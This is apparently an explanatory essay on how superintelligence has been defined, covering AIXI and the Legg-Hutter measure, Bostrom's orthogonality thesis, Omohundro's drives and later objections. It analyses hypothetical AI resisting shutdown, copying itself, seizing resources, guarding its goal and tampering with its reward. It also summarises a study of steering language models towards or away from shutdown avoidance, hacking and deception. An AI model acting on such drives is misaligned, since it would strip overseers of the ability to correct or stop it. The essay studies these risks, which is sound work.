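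Ranking agents across all computable environments requires weights, and the weights depend on the language. Without weights, one agent might count as better only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the toy case, an agent that earned 0.8 everywhere would beat the generalist by this test in any language. Across all computable environments, however, no agent loses such a comparison. Leike and Hutter proved this by constructing, for any two agents that behave differently, an environment that rewards the first for the action where they differ and punishes the second.

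### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The measure grew out of a theory of an ideal agent called AIXI. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) defined AIXI by combining decision theory, which shows how to act when the probabilities are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict when they are not.

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each a starting probability, or prior, proportional to 2^(−K). If the toy environments were the only ones, A would get about 76 per cent, B 19 per cent and C 5 per cent. After each observation and reward, AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. For example, if the first observation was impossible in A and equally likely in B and C, the probabilities would become 80 per cent for B and 20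 per cent for C. AIXI then works through the possible sequences of future actions and responses and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

It therefore starts with no facts about its world, not even whether its task is playing chess or repairing a bridge, and learns everything from experience. Its reward comes from outside. It gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score by construction, provided the measure and the agent use the same language.

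The agent with the highest score can still do worse than others in some environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" For the first twelve notes, a player who says "yes" wins the note. On the thirteenth, any sensible player says "yes" again, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter consider the intelligent action to be the one most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, so they judge the sensible player more intelligent despite being shot.

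No computer can run AIXI, because being certain of K would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those run forever. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter therefore described a version with limits on running time and program length, which still outperforms any other agent under the same limits. But Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. The intelligence score cannot be computed exactly either. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by testing an agent on randomly generated environment programs, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts such an estimate because the exact measure is unsuitable for testing real agents.

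AIXI can also behave badly if the language is poorly chosen. For any fixed course of behaviour, even a foolish one, Leike and Hutter construct a language that favours a world which looks ordinary while the agent follows the course but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. With a threshold of 0.01 in their construction, AIXI gives this world a probability of about 99 per cent. Departing from the course can then bring an expected reward of at most 0.0099, even if all other worlds give the maximum reward, so AIXI stays on the course as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience cannot correct the mistake, because AIXI would have to leave the course to see that this world is different. When predicting a series of ones and zeros, AIXI could get stuck with a method that is right a third of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

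Leike and Hutter agree that their language is unnatural, but banning such languages would require a satisfactory definition of a natural one, which nobody has found. Requiring short translations to and from a reference language moves the problem to the choice of reference. Their language can imitate an ordinary one with at most seven extra bits, so limiting the length of translations in that direction alone would not exclude it.

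Several results still hold in any language, including that pure prediction works. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, explains that changing the language alters the number of mistakes on a computable series only by a constant. A predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the consequences of what it did. In any language, AIXI therefore learns to predict the rewards of the course of action it follows, but it may never learn what another course would have earned.

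Extra exploration also helps. Leike and Hutter cite an agent, BayesExp, whose average performance eventually approaches the best available from its current position in every computable environment, whatever the language. It does this by trying actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where even the best policy gets almost no reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a seemingly gentler addition, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

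### Learning methods and trained systems

AIXI is a learning method, and what it can do in a given world depends on what it has observed there. A language model in everyday use is a trained system, the product of applying a learning method to a large body of text. If someone asked AIXI for the capital of Mongolia when it had just started running, it would not yet know English, while a trained model would answer at once. That would be a poor reason to call the model more intelligent, because only the model has had data to learn from.

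Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, argue instead that AIXI should be compared with a model's architecture together with its training algorithm, and that the two should be judged by total reward over a lifetime of learning. For a comparison with an already trained model, AIXI must first be given the same training data. Even then, a more specialised method such as a large neural network may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. As the set of tasks grows to include all computable ones, AIXI must eventually do better, though only on average and with the weights set by its own language.

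Legg and Hutter raise the same issue by comparing a child with an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult avoids mistakes the child still makes. They attribute solving a hard problem immediately to experience, and solving it after unlimited trial and error to patience. They place intelligence between the two, in learning as quickly as the problem allows. Ng, by contrast, counts a language model as intelligent wherever it reliably gives correct answers, even if its parameters are frozen and it can learn nothing more.

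The formula scores any rule for choosing actions, however the agent came by it. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score nearly as well as AIXI without learning anything, by storing AIXI's first moves in a gigantic table, since discounting makes later rewards count for little. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether a machine uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it succeeds in many environments.

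Stored knowledge raises an agent's score on this measure only when it helps the agent collect more reward. Facts about Mongolia, for example, help only in environments that contain something like Mongolia. Such environments probably carry a tiny share of the total weight, so adding an encyclopedia to an agent would hardly change its score, though it would help a great deal with the tasks that people care about. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much higher than some machine-learning programs, given how much of the brain specialises in handling the human senses. An agent could therefore do very well on this measure and, without further learning, still fall short of the working definition of ASI, which is about cognitive tasks that people recognise.

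AIXI also accumulates knowledge. It takes its whole history into account at every step, so everything it has observed stays available. This includes any fact it looks up, because a search is an action and its result is an observation. The imaginary system with the search engine has a limited context, so it can lose what it has looked up.

AIXI can begin without facts because it has unlimited computation. In Newell's terms, it relies entirely on deliberation, whereas a real machine also needs some preparation. Leike and Hutter showed that even an agent with unlimited computation can perform badly if its starting assumptions are bad enough. Assumptions that suit the actual world are a kind of knowledge, even if they include no specific facts about it. Genewein and colleagues suspect that the choice of language may matter in practice too, and suggest training models on as much data from interesting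 sources as possible. If they are right, a real system's training text serves part of the purpose that a well-chosen language would serve for AIXI.

### Where the goals are

The formula has no separate symbol for a goal. Legg and Hutter decided against building a goal into the agent because each agent would then have only one. They put the reward in the environment instead, much as a trainer uses treats to get a dog to do different tricks. The agent's final goal is always, in a narrow sense, to get as much reward as possible, but in a broader sense it is whatever the environment rewards.

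Two environments can have the same river, steel and weather, but one rewards the agent when a bridge stands and the other when it falls down. A program that simulates the second need be only slightly longer than one that simulates the first, so both count towards the score and neither counts as the better goal. A high score is therefore evidence of instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding effective ways to reach a given goal, but it is no evidence about whether the goal is worth having. An agent that minimised its reward as skilfully as AIXI maximises it would be just as hard to build, but Leike and Hutter note that it would have the lowest possible score.

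AIXI pursues reward, not intelligence for its own sake. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores only when it expects the information to increase its later reward, and stops once it is sufficiently certain. Learning is therefore an instrumental goal for AIXI, rather than a final goal as it is for a knowledge-seeking agent. A laboratory could aim for the highest possible Legg-Hutter score and still build a machine that pursued only reward.

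Placing the reward in the environment is partly a convenience. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents, and that the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person who touches it. But an agent with complete control over its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and issues the reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes rewards altogether. The environment supplies only observations, and a utility function, which somebody still has to choose, assigns a value to each possible history. A best policy is sure to exist if the function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make little difference to the value.

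### Intelligence as efficient optimisation

In October 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed ranking all possible outcomes by an agent's preferences and finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The smaller the fraction, the greater the agent's optimisation power. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes, or a quarter, are at least that good. Halving the whole twice gives a quarter, so the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimisation. A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits.

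The number of bits depends on how someone divides up the possible outcomes. If a more detailed description splits each of the six worse outcomes into ten, the same achievement is among the best two of 62 and comes to almost 5 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* raises a similar doubt about what exactly a million random tries would be. Yudkowsky's measure needs a way of weighing outcomes, though it needs no shortest programs, and the choice of weighting can affect the result much as the choice of programming language affects Legg and Hutter's.

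According to *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which summarises Yudkowsky's post of 28 October 2008, he measures intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used, or by the amount of optimisation that went into the system beforehand. Intelligence is then efficient optimisation across many domains. Yudkowsky calls natural selection stupid by human standards because it needs so much time and so many organisms to produce things like eyes and wings. The division also partly answers an early reader's objection that wealth and power, too, let people achieve unlikely goals, since a millionaire who gets a splendid house by hiring forty builders has used a lot of resources.

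Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would think it *more* intelligent because its brain was smaller. They seem right. A bare ratio of optimisation to resources used has a further problem, since a thermostat that achieves one bit of optimisation with almost no energy might score higher than an engineer who achieves a hundred bits with a great deal of it. Requiring success across many domains would exclude the thermostat, but it would not settle how to weigh breadth against resources used. But efficiency does capture what seems wrong with the gigantic table of answers, which would need an impossible amount of storage and whose author would have had to solve all the problems first.

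Dividing by earlier optimisation also reduces the credit a system gets for using stored knowledge. A system that repeats a proof from its training text relies on the work of the mathematician who found it, so on Yudkowsky's account it should get less credit than a system that finds the proof itself. The Legg-Hutter measure gives both the same score if they collect the same reward. But it is hard to see how anyone would calculate the earlier work behind a language model, since the people who wrote its training text did much of that work.

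## From 2008 to 2014: intelligence as a means to any goal

The Legg-Hutter measure ranks agents over all computable environments, most of which people would not recognise as tasks. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Nick Bostrom, 1998) instead compares machines with people. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including social skills, scientific creativity and "general wisdom". Like Good's ultraintelligent machine, it must outdo the best individuals, but Bostrom's definition does not require this in every field.

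The definition leaves open how anyone would build such an intellect. The intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) adds a human brain with extra circuitry. The definition also leaves open whether the intellect is conscious, so a machine that experiences nothing could qualify.

Later wordings changed the standard slightly. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, required an intellect to vastly outperform the best human brains. He ruled out Deep Blue because it was smart only at chess, and even there it was not vastly better than the best players. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* requires an intellect to do far better than "humans" in virtually all "domains of interest". Read literally, this is an easier test because it no longer specifies the best human brains. Benthall (2015), in *Don't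 Fear the Reaper*, calls the 2014 definition "fuzzy". The criticism has some merit, since the definition doesn't settle whether recalling facts from memory is a domain of interest.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The 2014 book also describes three forms that a superintelligence could take, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours. But a month-long laboratory experiment would still take a month, which for such a mind would be like waiting 83 years.

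A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on work they can divide up. Bostrom's earlier definitions excluded companies and the scientific community, because they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. The collective form therefore needs much better organisation, or many more members, than any existing institution has. Members of the reading group disagreed about how much adding people helps. One pointed out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, and claimed that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries.

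A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. It need not be faster than a person. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so all of them could eventually do the same things. For the collective form, this assumes that enough ordinary minds, given time, could design a mind of higher quality, which is roughly what AI companies are trying to do.

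None of the three forms includes a purpose. Bostrom said in 2003 that a general superintelligence would be capable of initiative and might be better thought of as an autonomous agent than as a tool, but this was a prediction, not part of the definition. The phrase "general wisdom" is harder to reconcile with this, because people often call someone wise partly for caring about the right things. By 2012, at least, Bostrom could not have wanted superintelligence to require wisdom in that sense.

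### One planner with three goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he meant something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent.

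A simple planner shows the mechanism. Imagine a program that controls a dam. It has a model of the river, which predicts the outcome of each plan, and a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The program chooses the plan with the highest number. Suppose that the model makes these predictions for the coming week:

| Plan | Electricity (megawatt-hours) | Salmon that get upstream | Farmland flooded (hectares) |
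|---|---|---|---|
| Send all the water through the turbines | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Send half of it down the fish ladder | 500 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Open the floodgates | 0 | 300 | 400 |

The program runs the turbines if its utility function counts megawatt-hours, uses the fish ladder if it counts salmon, and opens the floodgates if it counts flooded hectares. The model and the search are the same in each case. A more accurate model would make every version better at reaching its goal, including the version that ruins the farms. Forecasts about the river don't determine which quantity the program should maximise.

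The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume made a similar distinction between belief and desire in people. As Bostrom reports his view, beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. A woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. In the dam program, the river model corresponds to belief and the utility function to desire. If Hume was right, a machine could not acquire a new motive merely by becoming intelligent enough to discover some truth, such as that flooding farms is wrong.

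But Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs motivate on their own, he says, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or might have an inner structure so strange that nothing in it corresponds to belief or desire. He argues similarly about the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this indifference is irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in the relevant sense.

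This protects the thesis partly by defining intelligence narrowly. Someone who thinks an intelligent being must also be able to judge which goals are worth having is using the word in a broader sense, and the thesis does not refute them. The narrow sense suits Bostrom's purpose, which was to predict what powerful systems would do. In 2003 he had already accepted that a superintelligence might be better than people at moral reasoning, so far as ethics has answers that reasoning can find, but he said its designers would have to choose its original motives. The flooding program could likewise answer every question in an ethics exam correctly and still open the gates.

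Bostrom also warns against expecting machines to have human motives. An alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He admits that some goals may not be compatible with every level of intelligence. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an agent that could change itself and badly wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

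### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, remarked that the original thesis, "taken literally, is false", and defended a narrower one. His version excludes goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. The second exclusion is meant mainly to rule out goals like being stupid, but it also rules out the goal of becoming as intelligent as possible. A machine could surely be very intelligent and have that final goal, which Bostrom's broader thesis includes as one possible goal among many.

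Armstrong points out that for a design like the dam program, the thesis is trivially true, because a programmer can replace the utility function with any other. AIXI likewise pursues whatever the reward signal rewards. But neural networks and human beings have no separate part holding their goals that could be swapped, so Armstrong needs other arguments for them. He argues that human goals already vary enormously, and that builders could give an AI any goal a person has had and then make it more extreme. He also argues that people can pursue goals that are not their own. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at whatever the gunman wants, and his intelligence is unchanged. Armstrong suggests that a machine could work similarly, with one part checking progress towards a goal and punishing the rest when it falls short.

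His more interesting argument starts with an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level AI with some goal could ask the oracle about each available action and take the one that best serves the goal. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with that goal, so anyone who denies the thesis apparently must also deny that such an oracle is possible. The argument works only if the oracle answers honestly whatever goal its answers will serve, and if the human-level AI can either think of good actions to ask about or ask the oracle to suggest them. These assumptions are substantial, but they seem easier to accept than the claim that superhuman prediction works only in the service of a few goals.

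Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligences would converge on a small set of goals. For that to happen, nearly all the builders who wanted other goals would have to fail in their attempts to prevent it. He borrows a joke from an online commentator, who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The joke is less persuasive about general systems, because a superintelligence, unlike a chess computer, would know a great deal about hunger. The disagreement is over whether that knowledge would affect its goals. Philosophers and AI researchers have since pressed this objection and others.

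### Possible, easy or likely

People use the orthogonality thesis to support at least three claims. One is that highly intelligent minds with almost any final goal are possible. Another is that all such minds are equally easy to build. The strongest is that training will produce strange or harmful goals.

The arguments give good reason to think that intelligence could serve any goal. The dam program is a working example at low intelligence, AIXI is a theoretical example at the highest, and it is hard to see what would rule out everything between them.

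Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. He thinks a worrying goal, such as only calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build into a machine than humanlike values.

The arguments also do not show what training will produce. Armstrong says that a particular team using particular methods will build the first advanced AIs, and that the team will probably aim for a small region of the possible goals and may miss it. He concludes that the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Even if most possible goals would be bad for people, it does not follow that a superintelligence will probably have a bad one, because training does not pick a goal at random. Finding out what training does to goals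 requires studying trained systems.

### Omohundro's drives

Although final goals can vary widely, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that some of an agent's behavior can be predicted without knowing its goal. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". In a March 2008 talk, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't win games while it is off, so it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, since more time, space, matter and energy would help it play more or better chess.

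The robot would also protect its goal. If someone changed it to want to lose, it would win fewer games, which would be a bad result by its present standard. Omohundro admits some odd exceptions, such as when storing part of a goal takes more resources than that part is ever likely to be worth. The exact goal also matters a great deal. If the utility function rewards a high number in the register that counts victories, the robot can raise the number and stop playing.

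He starts with self-improvement. An agent that finds a faster way to learn or calculate performs better "forever", so he expects such systems to be strongly motivated to improve themselves and to treat any barriers to this as problems to solve. They would also try to remove inconsistencies in their preferences. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money driving between the three cities.

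Bostrom developed these ideas into the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because these would help achieve many different final goals in many situations. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observes that most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do it.

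Cognitive enhancement, which means becoming more rational or intelligent, is on the list because better decisions help with almost any goal. Agents will value many kinds of information for the same reason. But Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro about how widely this applies. An agent that never expects to meet anyone who could exploit its inconsistencies may not bother to remove them, and one with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence or knowledge of its own. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

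### When self-improvement pays

Suppose an agent produces one unit of something it values at each step. It could instead spend 20 steps improving itself, producing nothing during that time, and then produce two units per step.

| Steps available | Output without improvement | Output with improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 160 |

With T steps, the agent gets T units if it starts work immediately and 2 × (T − 20) if it improves itself first. The two are equal at 40 steps, so an agent with more time than that has a reason to become more intelligent even if it doesn't value intelligence at all. With less time, it has a reason not to. If 20 steps of improvement raised the rate by only 10 per cent, the agent would need more than 220 steps to get more units by improving itself first.

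A limited goal can also remove the reason for an agent to improve itself. An agent that wants exactly 30 units as soon as possible finishes in 30 steps if it starts at once, and in 35 if it improves itself first. Changing its own software might also damage an agent's goal by accident, so Omohundro expects agents to study themselves carefully first. If such an accident would leave the agent producing nothing of value, a 37.5 per cent chance of it would cancel everything the agent stood to gain from self-improvement in a run of 100 steps.

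Suppose the agent can repeat the improvement, with each further 20 steps doubling its rate again. Over 100 steps, two rounds yield 240 units and three yield 320. A fourth also yields 320, and a fifth leaves no time to produce anything. An agent whose only goal is output therefore stops after three or four rounds. An agent whose final goal is its own intelligence would use all 100 steps to improve itself and produce nothing. The two would behave identically for the first few rounds, so an observer watching a machine improve itself could not yet tell whether it was pursuing intelligence as a means or as an end.

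In Bostrom's most dramatic case, the period is very long and the gain very large. An agent with fairly unbounded goals that could become the first superintelligence, and so shape the future as it liked, would place enormous instrumental value on cognitive enhancement. An agent with a modest goal may also keep acquiring resources after achieving it. Bostrom imagines one that has made the 32 paperclips it was meant to make. If acquiring more resources has no downside and it has nothing better to do, it may keep doing so to check again that there really are 32.

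Further improvements may also get harder. If the second doubling in the example takes 40 steps instead of 20, the agent again ends up with 160 units, so the second doubling gains it nothing. Benthall examines this with a model from Bostrom's book, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate and there is no intelligence explosion.

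Benthall then asks how an agent could improve its predictions by changing only itself. It can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without evidence. More data would help, but the data has to come from outside. These limits are real, but that doesn't mean any actual machine is close to them. A program that runs a thousand times slower than its hardware allows could still become much faster. The point about data seems the strongest, because an agent can't find out whether the ferry is running today by rewriting its own code.

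### Whether a useful goal is one an agent will pursue

Recent work has looked more closely at whether an agent will pursue a goal because it would be useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that several standard statements of the thesis say only that certain goals are *useful* for many ends. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents will pursue these goals, and to an extreme degree. In the paper's example, most people hope to be paid every month, but few rob banks for money, and very few seek permanent control over humanity, even though it would be useful to them.

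Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formally analyzes the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal and finds at least some truth in it. But the idea has limited use in prediction, because one often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney finds it more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This matters for superintelligence, because a superintelligent agent is more likely than a person to be in that position.

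Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested how easily instructions change these tendencies in language models. The test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 hand-written scenarios involving behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, self-replication, hacking and deception. Hoscilowicz added one of two short endings to each prompt. The pro-instrumental ending told the model to prioritise uninterrupted completion of its objective and preserve its ability to act. The anti-instrumental ending required openness and compliance with human overrides, and forbade behaviour such as deception and resisting shutdown. Another language model then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the instrumental behaviour being tested.

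The models were versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion or 30 billion parameters. "Base" models were trained only to predict text, "instruct" models were further trained to follow instructions, and "thinking" models were further trained to reason for longer. The table gives the percentage of usable answers that the judge classed as instrumental.

| Model | Pro-instrumental ending | Anti-instrumental ending |
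|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, base | 65.9 | 23.5 |
| 4 billion, instruct | 71.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 billion, thinking | 81.7 | 9.9 |
| 30 billion, base | 60.0 | 25.4 |
| 30 billion, instruct | 81.7 | 2.8 |
| 30 billion, thinking | 73.2 | 4.2 |

The large gaps are the main result, and they suggest that Omohundro's qualification, "unless explicitly counteracted", is important. A few sentences counteracted most of the behaviour in these models, at least in what they wrote. Being so easy to steer would also help an attacker who wanted to encourage the behaviour. Some of the fall came from outright refusals, which rose from 12.7 to 19.7 per cent for the larger instruct model.

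The results are weaker evidence about instrumental convergence itself. The pro-instrumental ending more or less gives the model the instrumental goals, whereas the thesis predicts that an agent will find them while pursuing some other goal. Every reported run used one of the two endings, so the results don't show how often the models would propose such behaviour unprompted. The models also wrote only one answer per scenario and did not have to pursue anything over time. The larger instruct model's lower rate under the anti-instrumental ending means little, because the percentages fit 2 answers out of 71 for the larger model and 3 out of 71 for the smaller, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into gaps of a few points.

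Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains what instrumental goals are through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Wood need not be flat and steady by nature, but it must be both to serve as a bed. Similarly, when people give an AI system a long-term goal, certain conditions become necessary for reaching it, whether or not anyone intended them. Other instrumental behaviour may arise by accident, when training, a user's request and the system's surroundings combine in unforeseen ways. Fourie concludes that instrumental goals are features of such systems, and that people should manage these goals rather than expect to eliminate them like software bugs.

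"Necessary" fits some of these goals better than others. The chess robot must be running to play. The agent with 100 steps doesn't have to improve itself, because it gets 100 units without doing so, and an agent with 30 steps does worse if it improves itself. Greater intelligence is therefore often useful to a system with a goal, but a designer can change the circumstances so that it isn't.

Fourie suggests doing this by shortening the period over which a system plans, so that it has less need to acquire resources or preserve itself. In the numerical example, any limit below 40 steps would remove the reason for self-improvement. But many useful tasks concern the distant future. An engineer who wants a bridge repair to last fifty years needs a system that considers all fifty. The engineer would have to limit how long the system acts while still having it consider what happens to the bridge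 afterwards.

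## From 2013 to 2026: objections that intelligence shapes its own goals

Omohundro and Bostrom expected agents to become more intelligent for the sake of some other goal. Nick Land, a British philosopher, reversed this view in blog posts from 2013 onwards. He thinks the instrumental goals on Omohundro's list are the only goals intelligent beings really have. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog post about the dispute, quotes the central claim: "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes".

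Land argues from biology that nature has only ever produced a final goal by exaggerating an instrumental one. The taste for sugar seems to be an example. It began as a means of survival, because animals that liked sweet food got more energy and left more offspring, but people now eat cake because they enjoy it. Intelligence helps with nearly everything, so Land expects it to become the greatest of these exaggerated goals. He adds that a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete any mind with a different final goal.

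But the cake example also counts against his argument. People who know why they like sugar and what it does to their teeth still eat it. If a goal can persist after it stops being useful, Omohundro's drives might explain where goals come from without being the only goals. The claim about competition doesn't depend on the biology, and later writers have developed it further.

Land also adapts a thought experiment common in writing on AI risk, in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he opposes killing and can foresee what he would do after taking it. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he cannot foresee without taking it. Land says that refusing this pill means trusting something else over intelligence as a guide to what to do, and that anyone who argues for refusing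 is already relying on thought.

Gandhi has more than two options, though. He could look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first find out which of his values the pill is likely to change. Relying on thought also doesn't commit him to wanting more of it above all else, just as a hiker who relies on a map to get home needn't spend the rest of the day looking for a better one.

### Taylor's middle position

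Yudkowsky's online reference page *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, which is only about what is possible, from a strong form. The strong form adds that there is no special difficulty in an intelligent agent having a given goal, beyond that of computing how to achieve it. Yudkowsky points out that if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them.

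Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, mainly attacks the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She takes it to imply that an agent's program is about as long as the program for its intelligence plus the description of its goal. Taylor also rejects the opposite extreme, an idea she takes from Land and calls diagonality, on which final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. In her view, agents don't divide neatly into goals that thinking doesn't change and beliefs that thinking settles. Some parts of an agent, she says, are "oblique", so thinking changes them but doesn't make them the same in every agent.

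One of her arguments is that an agent's preferences change as it becomes more intelligent, at least by becoming more consistent. Avoiding circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's driver between three cities, takes a huge amount of calculation in a complicated world, so only very intelligent agents can come close. This seems right, but consistency doesn't determine what an agent wants. An agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples can both be perfectly consistent.

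Another argument is that behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from values. Suppose a café owner thinks sun and rain equally likely. Tables outside are worth 10 to her if it is sunny and 0 if it rains, while tables inside are worth 4 if it is sunny and 8 if it rains. The averages are 5 for outside and 6 for inside, so she puts the tables inside. A second owner thinks rain twice as likely as sun but cares half as much about what happens on rainy days. Her averages are about 3.3 and 4, in the same proportion, so she makes the same choice. Taylor shows that, in general, beliefs can be traded against values in this way without changing behaviour. Since intelligence changes beliefs, she doubts that values are independent of intelligence. She admits that this is one of her weaker arguments. Someone who could read the owner's mind, or the code of the dam program with its separate river model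 and utility function, would have evidence beyond behaviour.

Taylor's argument from changing concepts is better. An agent states its goal in terms of what it thinks exists, and becoming more intelligent changes what it thinks exists. Suppose a machine has the goal of maximising the number of living things, and then discovers viruses. It has to decide whether they count, and the original goal doesn't settle the question. A more intelligent machine will run into more cases like this. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for carrying an old goal over into new concepts, and says she would change her mind on this point if someone found one.

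A designer who deliberately keeps beliefs and goals apart may also fail. If part of an AI system searches through a vast number of possible programs, it may find one that is itself a capable agent with different goals, and that program may take over the system. Some goals are also too big for any agent. *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* points out that an agent inside the world is always smaller than the world, so even a superintelligence could not hold every concept that a goal might involve. Armstrong had already excluded goals of that size, but the goal of making paperclips is not that large.

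Taylor concludes that nobody can align a superintelligence with current human values, and that people should think about smaller increases in intelligence in the near future. One reader replied that if mature superintelligences could end up with different values, it matters as much as ever which values they have. Taylor answered that people have less influence over this than the reply suggests, because their values would have to survive translation into quite different concepts. That may be so, but it can still be worth passing on an approximate version of a goal when an exact one is hard to pass on.

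### Whether competition favours intelligence for its own sake

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on the discussion site LessWrong in April 2026, recasts Land's view as a claim about selection. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible, but denies that a mind which reflects on itself and keeps improving will stay bound to a crude goal left over from training. It argues that among agents competing in complex environments, those whose goals directly involve becoming more intelligent have an advantage.

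The main argument is that a simple goal takes extra work to keep. A paperclip maximiser has to learn physics, economics and strategy, just as a rival that pursues capability directly does. Unlike that rival, it must also keep the idea of a paperclip usable as its other concepts change, keep paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable.

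How much this extra work matters depends on whether it is continual or done only once. Suppose two agents start with equal resources, but the rival's grow by 10 per cent at each step and the paperclip maximiser's by 9 per cent because of the extra work. After 100 steps the rival has about 2.5 times as much, and after 500 steps about 96 times as much, so even a small handicap matters if it lasts. But if the paperclip maximiser spends 1 per cent of its resources once, on restating its goal in terms of the new physics, it stays just 1 per cent behind. The essay's argument depends on a lasting handicap, but the essay gives little reason to expect one. Engineers know about atoms and still recognise bridges easily, and the description of a paperclip doesn't get longer when an agent's resources grow from a factory to a galaxy.

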